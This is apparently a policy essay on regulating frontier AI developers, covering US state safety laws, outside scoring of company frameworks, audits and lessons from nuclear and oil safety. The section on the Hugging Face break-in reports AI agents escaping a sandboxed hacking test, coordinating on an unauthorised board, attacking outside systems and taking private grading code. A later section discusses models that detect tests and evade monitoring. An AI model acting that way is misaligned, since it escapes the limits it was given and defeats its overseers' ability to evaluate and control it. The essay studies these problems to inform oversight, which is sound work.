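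Most of the rules concern safety frameworks, in which a company explains which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Many developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published one and six, including France's Mistral, that promised to but did not.

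### What the rules demand

California acted first with SB 53 (reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), which became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework covering ten topics, including their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, their safeguards, their use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

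The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards in its framework, but it must then follow them. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company the duties cover.

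New York's RAISE Act copies most of this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each. Developers must also pay the running costs of a new state office that will oversee them. Legislators dropped provisions in earlier drafts that would have required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

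Illinois restored the audit with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and audits start a year later (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law built on the same template. In an earlier text of the bill, the duty to publish a framework also starts only in 2028 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not tie the fee to the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, and assesses its internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

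The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. Officials can judge the framework against those criteria, whereas California's law gives them no such standard.

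The newest commitments are voluntary. Companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027.

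| Measure | Applies from | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | August 2025 | A document that meets set criteria, and a process for managing risk |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | A document, and a process for following it |
| White House accord | 31 December 2026 | A process: safety teams and auditors |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | A document, and a process for following it |
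| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | A document, and a process that outsiders check |

None of these measures includes a government-set level of risk that a developer must stay below. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. But it does not forbid a company to release a model that its own tests suggest could cause one, unless the company's framework forbids it. In the National Academies' terms, these are macro-means rules, like the duty to write a safety case. The HSE can refuse a safety case, but a developer does not need a state official to accept its framework before releasing a model.

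The state laws punish a company for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise little. A provision that the company "may" stop development is much harder to break than one that it "will". Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation in California is legally unclear.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. Two researchers split the criteria and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each one, and two more checked the scores for consistency. The median total was 18 per cent, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could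 have promised far more by adopting practices already in their competitors' frameworks.

On risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or lower. Nvidia scored highest, at 75 per cent, because it promised regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audits. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, a practice close to the centre of what INSAG meant by safety culture.

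These scores measure written promises, as the researchers acknowledge. A company's score can therefore be better or worse than its habits deserve. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine companies using documents and other evidence, including test results, incidents and answers to a questionnaire. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, collected the evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. Companies gain credit for answering the questionnaire.

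| Developer | SaferAI, total | SaferAI, governance | Index, overall | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | C | C− |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | F | F |

Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese developer Z.ai each got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got higher than a D+ on preparing for the loss of control over very advanced AI.

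The same companies lead both assessments, but neither rates them well. The most revealing disagreement is over xAI. SaferAI gave it 50 per cent on risk culture, partly because its framework mentioned that it might survey employees about future developments. The institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Stelling and colleagues themselves note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that it had promised.

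Stelling and colleagues also found that two companies had weakened their frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" show them unredacted documents. Google DeepMind removed the names of the three internal councils that reviewed its decisions and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Neither company gave a clear justification. Both revisions came before SB 53 took effect, so fear of fines under it probably does not explain them. The law would now require the companies to publish their reasons for a material change.

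### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but some broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

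OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and published a report on it. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the report describes agents that combined several software flaws to escape the test and reach another company's working systems. OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July five agents had run commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code. Outside testers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents.

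California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The courts have not yet ruled on the claim. The state's argument resembles the general duty of care that Hopkins recommended for oil companies, which covers hazards that no rule mentions.

SB 53 covers the hazard only loosely. OpenAI's framework had to describe how the company manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use, but a description can satisfy that duty even if the safeguards are weak. It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. Three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happened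 outside a test meant to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that it was running a hacking test, and the state could answer that nobody designed the test to make the agents leave it.

Outsiders had noticed related weaknesses beforehand. SaferAI gave OpenAI 10 per cent, the lowest score of any company, for explaining what level of security would be enough to contain a dangerous model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers, using evidence from before the break-in, advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before broad use rather than after. These warnings concerned policy and did not predict this particular failure.

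### Three dismissed researchers

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

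Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing what the researchers sent to METR. OpenAI may legitimately protect some secrets, and evaluators are not entitled to every document. But if other safety staff now believe that talking to an evaluator can end their careers, they will tell evaluators less, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Fear of punishment also led workers at Texas City to say less.

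California's SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR, although other state laws may offer some protection. The OpenAI framework that SaferAI scored did not promise to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and it got 25 per cent on that criterion. Anthropic and G42 got 90 per cent. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

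### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had the strongest public commitments of any developer. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that SaferAI scored committed the company to pause training more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version that removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic argued at length that one company stopping does little good if competitors with weaker safeguards carry on. Its earlier policy contained similar reasoning. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another company had passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

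This may well be true of one company's decision, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none will stop. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Its reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and advised Anthropic to restore its commitment. BP made a similar appeal to common practice when it told OSHA that most refineries had relief valves like its own.

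Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop together on verifiable terms. Neither has defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended.

Stelling and colleagues consider Anthropic's revision a better way to change a policy than the unexplained edits by xAI and Google DeepMind. Publishing the reasons lets critics respond to them, but it does not make the new policy as strong as the old one.

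The change also exposes a possible gap in California's law, SB 53. In December 2025, weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive. If the compliance framework is the document that satisfies the law, the attorney general may have no power to hold Anthropic to the fuller policy.

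### Paper compliance, missing rules and extra effort

The clearest signs of paper compliance are frameworks that use words such as "may" and "as appropriate" in place of commitments. A company can cover all ten of California's topics this way and still be free to do almost anything. Such a framework resembles BP's oil spill cleanup plan, which the regulator approved but which was nearly useless when oil spilled in the Gulf. The comparison is not exact, because no catastrophe has tested the AI frameworks.

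The break-in at Hugging Face mostly shows that a rule is missing. SB 53 does not specify how securely a company must isolate agents during a test, or require an outside inspection of the arrangements first. The dismissals show another gap, since staff who talk to outside evaluators lack clear protection. If the court accepts California's argument, the company will also have broken a broad duty, as BP did at Macondo, and government will again have enforced such a duty only after the harm.

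Developers have also done more than the law requires. Several wrote frameworks before any US law required them, as the California legislature acknowledged in SB 53. OpenAI has the institute's highest grade for risk assessment because it runs a broad set of tests and works with several kinds of outside tester. Anthropic promised not to use contracts to stop former employees from criticising its safety publicly. Some of these efforts go beyond what BP did before Texas City. But a company can withdraw a voluntary effort when it becomes burdensome, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

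Barkett and colleagues argue that developers could complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. They think each model released without a catastrophe makes the next release easier to justify, much as each successful space shuttle flight made damaged seals look more acceptable before Challenger broke apart in 1986. They chose their three cases because investigators had documented them unusually thoroughly, and they accept that the cases cannot show how often such drift ends in disaster. Still, their argument applies to any law that rewards a company for completing its own procedures.

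### What auditors would have to examine

The Illinois audit will show whether a developer followed its own plan. It will reveal less about whether the plan was good enough, although the auditor must assess the company's internal controls. Anthropic's earlier policy promised outside reviews about once a year but similarly limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". BP's refinery audits had much the same limit.

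In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose more demanding audits that would examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff, see confidential records, and compare the company with good practice as well as with its own policies. A finding would expire when the system it described had changed too much, because an AI model can change within days.

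One proposal for auditing frontier AI developers describes four levels of assurance. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and take less on trust. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically possible, so for now a developer determined to mislead its auditors might succeed.

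The proposal warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". To prevent this, it suggests stopping companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor and requiring a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry. A separate body would check the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Some of the proposal's many contributors work for organizations that might do the auditing, so they have an interest in the idea, but they also know from experience how much access developers allow.

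Illinois's rules already cover part of this by separating the auditor's finances from the developer's and giving the auditor access to unredacted documents. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Under the White House accord, the six companies will hire their auditors before the minimum standards are published, and the public will not know until publication whether the auditors must look beyond the paperwork.

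## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI

AI companies and lawmakers are borrowing several remedies from older industries, including outside auditors, safety cases, industry inspectors and shared insurance. These remedies worked only under certain conditions. For example, a regulator and an insurer backed INPO's inspections. The table compares American nuclear power after 1979 with frontier AI in December 2026.

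| Condition | Remedy that most needs it | US nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard that engineers understand | Safety cases, detailed rules | Yes, with gaps | Partly |
| Stable technology | Detailed rules | Mostly | No |
| A licence the government can withdraw | Penalties, peer inspection | Yes | No |
| A disaster that would hurt every company | Peer inspection | Yes | Partly |
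| An insurer who sees the grades | Peer inspection | Yes | No grades exist |
| Experienced inspectors | Safety cases, peer inspection | Yes | Few |
| Companies that lose little by sharing | Peer inspection | Mostly | Only for some information |

Frontier AI does not fully meet any of the seven conditions. But nuclear utilities also had no joint inspectors or grades before Three Mile Island. Companies and governments could create some of the missing conditions, such as a licence or shared insurance. Others depend on the technology and are harder to change.

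*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and is developing fast in an uncertain direction. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful, because we learn something even when we find that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study nuclear power, but not to copy it. Much of the work she reviewed also concerns the early atomic age, arms races and treaties, and we can learn little from these about how to inspect a company.

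### Predicting what a model will do

By 1979 engineers could calculate how much heat a reactor gives off after shutdown and how much water is needed to cool it. AI developers have no accepted method for predicting what a new model will be able to do, so they train it and then test it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes these tests as an immature science. Rewording a prompt can change a score significantly, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe.

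Even a clear test result can be hard to interpret. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Righetti thinks that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

Frontier AI differs from nuclear power less than it seems, because knowing the physics did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators misunderstood a small leak. Kroll and colleagues argue that existing safety science applies to AI even though the technology is new. They list familiar failings in the technology industry, including cultures of "no bad news", permanent rush, weak internal controls and too much faith in technical fixes. They also treat a model as one part of a larger system, which can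 fail even when every part works as specified.

The argument by Kroll and colleagues partly fits the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's arrangements for containing its agents failed. But they decline to treat AI as a source of disaster in itself, so their argument does not cover a model that works against its developer. Lessons about budgets, overtime and bad news carry over because they do not depend on knowing how a model works, but an inspector deciding whether a new model is safe to release needs more than that.

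AI's rapid change is a further difficulty, although offshore drilling also changed fast when it moved into deep water. Lord Cullen's solution was to make companies justify their own methods. That could suit AI better than detailed rules, which can fall years behind, as offshore standards did. Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who would revise the computing thresholds in AI laws as often as every couple of months, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

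### Competitors as inspectors

When American utilities founded INPO, most had regional monopolies, so a utility lost no customers by showing engineers from another state how it ran its plant. AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, and an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic could learn a great deal that would help OpenAI.

Competition also discourages caution. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) writes that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who would pay for its next model. He blames this pressure for Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause and for OpenAI's shorter testing before release. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are especially dangerous when competitors are closely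 matched. In that model, spending on safety can even increase the risk, because it encourages companies to release immature systems sooner.

The nuclear industry was also fragmented before 1979, but its utilities were not rivals, so they had little to lose by talking to one another. Offshore drilling is more like frontier AI. Oil companies compete for leases and guard their technology, and their Center for Offshore Safety has no peer inspections or grades. AI developers, left to themselves, would probably build a similar organization.

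Even so, competitors can share some safety information without giving away much. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards. The scale, described in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), rates a jailbreak by the capability it unlocks, its scope and how easily someone could use it. A company can report this rating without revealing how it trained the model.

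### Copies that nobody can recall

The NRC could shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant with one order because the plant was in a fixed place. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, that runs on any computers powerful enough. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, shutting down the developer does not stop others from running copies. Hatz cites a 2022 study by Ord that describes how Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security. Ord expects that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as closely guarded as Los Alamos.

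A government can still stop a model that only its developer runs. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department imposed export controls after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, forcing the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. The government had used a power much like withdrawing a licence, but it had no published standards like those a reactor's owner must meet to get permission to restart.

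Governments may also find AI supplies easier to control than nuclear supplies. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chip controls could therefore limit who trains the most capable new models. They would do much less to limit the use of existing copies, because running a model takes far less computing than training it.

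### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a valve, a model may act differently when it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call it "deceptive alignment" when a model behaves well in training and testing so that it can pursue other aims later. Scholefield and colleagues note that the International AI Safety Report, a 2025 review with contributions from 33 countries, lists situational awareness and scheming among the capabilities that could help a model escape human control.

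The calculation used earlier for meltdowns also applies to AI models. If a model does nothing dangerous in 10,000 independent tests, the upper limit on its rate of dangerous behaviour is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day would behave dangerously about 300 times a day. The limit holds for real work only if the model behaves the same way there as in tests, and a model that can tell the two apart may not.

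People also behave differently under inspection. At Peach Bottom, engineers stationed on every shift exposed the sleeping operators, which INPO's visiting inspectors had not done. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models continuously in ordinary use, including use inside the company. This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because a capable model might learn to evade the monitoring too.

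### Can the law make companies share a disaster?

Rees thought fear of a public backlash made nuclear utilities depend on one another. The law also made them do so. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor operator must buy as much private insurance as it can get, and must also help pay for the damage if an accident at any company's reactor exceeds that company's insurance. Reddy, writing on a personal blog, says this gave every operator a stake in the others' safety. Devanney, another blogger, calls the act a "suicide pact" and thinks utilities understood what it meant only after Three Mile Island.

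AI developers have no such arrangement, and a public backlash might not hurt them all equally. Governments replaced nuclear power with other sources of electricity, but they may be as reluctant to close the AI industry as to close every bank. After the Hugging Face break-in, California sued only OpenAI. But the White House pressed OpenAI soon after the government had restricted Anthropic, so one company's model can cause trouble for another.

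Suppose a shared-liability law makes six developers split equally any damage that one of them cannot pay for, and an accident leaves $12 billion unpaid, so each owes $2 billion. If one developer takes a precaution that cuts the chance of such an accident by 0.1 percentage points, each of the others saves an expected $2 million, which gives them a reason to inspect it. But the developer taking the precaution also saves only $2 million, although the precaution is worth $12 million to the group. Sharing therefore weakens each company's reason to be careful, unless the company at fault must first pay as much as it can.

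Private insurers could not cover such sums. Thomas notes that America's nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single airliner. Insurance against hacking is also a discouraging precedent. For decades insurers did little to reduce the risk, because companies' data were secret and quickly went out of date. Insurers have recently done better by requiring basic precautions, such as prompt software updates.

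The nuclear utilities' joint insurer can also base its prices on INPO's grades. Nobody inspects and grades AI developers in comparable depth, so an AI insurer would have to rely largely on what the companies said about themselves.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use AI companies' expertise and resources to deal with new risks, and that industry bodies have been key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. The claim about industry bodies is plausible but unproven for nuclear power.

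People also disagree about why INPO worked. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits the participation of top executives and harsh but private criticism rather than federal authority or penalties. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that the regulator's power to revoke licences still matters when peer pressure fails. Peach Bottom, where INPO's criticism alone was not enough, supports the second view.

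Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum. By April 2026, according to Thomas, every major American developer except xAI belonged to it.

| | INPO | Center for Offshore Safety | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Separate body, but utility executives sit on its board | Part of API, the oil industry's lobby | Separate body that its members founded and fund |
| Inspection | Its own staff and engineers from other utilities | Audit firms that it accredits | None |
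| Sanctions | Bad grades, higher premiums, reports to the NRC, suspension | Can withhold a certificate | No legal power to punish members |

The Forum is closer to INPO in independence than the offshore Center is, but it is weaker than both on inspection and sanctions. It helps members agree on methods, such as the jailbreak scale.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want a stronger standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the plan on 15 September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the companies hope to launch the body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify auditors.

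Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Membership is compulsory, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve FINRA's rules. The AI companies plan to start without government oversight, and nobody has specified what enforcement powers the new body would have. The plan therefore leaves out the features that make FINRA hard to ignore, much as the offshore industry left out INPO's grades.

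The companies first wanted federal supervision. Li (2026), in a Chinese-language article for the news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the idea stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta will probably be outside the first round of evaluations. Li also quotes a skeptic who had worked with the Forum and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organization.

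Meta and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

Thomas proposes restoring the missing features by law. Congress would require frontier developers to join a safety body whose board had two or three more independent governors than industry ones. An agency in the Commerce Department would approve the body's rules and write its own if the body failed to act. The law would exempt cooperation on safety from antitrust rules, which oil companies had worried about too. A charge on computing would pay for staff, and Thomas expects good engineers to cost about $1 million a year each.

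Like INPO's defenders, Thomas expects companies to support enforcement because each wants its rivals inspected. But the companies may all want the same rule relaxed, and an AI body with perhaps a dozen members would be more exposed to that pressure than FINRA. Thomas relies on the independent governors and the agency to guard against it.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, raises two further problems. Companies that pay their own evaluator resemble the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An AI inspector's findings would also be national security secrets, since a report on how a model could help build a weapon might itself be dangerous. INPO chooses to keep its grades secret, but an AI inspector would have to withhold much of its evidence. It could still publish a grade, but the public would have little other information.

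Some lawmakers prefer several competing private inspectors. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal officials. Supporters expect competition to keep the verifiers' technical standards up to date, but a developer could choose the most lenient verifier. An American nuclear utility cannot do this, because the industry has only one such body, INPO.

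### Safety cases for AI

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and AI researchers have been adapting them since 2024. Google DeepMind and Anthropic mention them in their safety frameworks. In a typical AI safety case, the developer argues that a model cannot do serious harm because it lacks the necessary skills. For instance, the developer tests the model on tasks that a serious cyberattack would require and, if the model fails them, argues that it could not carry out the attack.

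*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI safety cases leave out much of the method that older industries use. In those industries, engineers start the safety case with the design and keep revising it until the system retires. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions its makers took throughout its development, and firing birds into it is only one check. Developers start most AI safety cases after the model exists, and base the claim that it is safe to release on tests that found nothing wrong. The paper warns that this could lead to "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

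They also criticise a research agenda for implying that arguments about a developer's organization and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think more capable systems are more likely to need a safe organization around them, because developers understand those systems less well, and the records of BP and Occidental support this view.

They want developers to start the safety case before training, for example by considering whether to leave out data that could teach a model about weapons. They also want managers to weigh the dangers of a design that improves performance but hides the model's reasoning. This is good advice when developers know what a design choice will do, but often they don't know until they have trained the model, so the case would be weakest where the hazard is least understood. It could still cover the environment the model runs in. Before OpenAI let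 its agents attempt hacking tasks, for example, a safety case would have had to explain why the agents could not escape the test environment, and a critical reader could have challenged the explanation.

Frontier AI mostly lacks a regulator who judges safety cases. No American law requires AI developers to have a regulator judge their safety case before work starts, and none imposes a general duty to reduce risk. Hopkins considers both necessary. The ALARP test, which asks whether risk is as low as reasonably practicable, would be harder to apply to AI than to offshore drilling because nobody has a reliable estimate of AI's risk.

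The AI researcher Greenblatt has a different objection to AI safety cases. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. The Nimrod aircraft's safety case shows the danger of an organization granting its own approval. Illinois's auditors will not have the HSE's power to reject a weak argument before a model is released.
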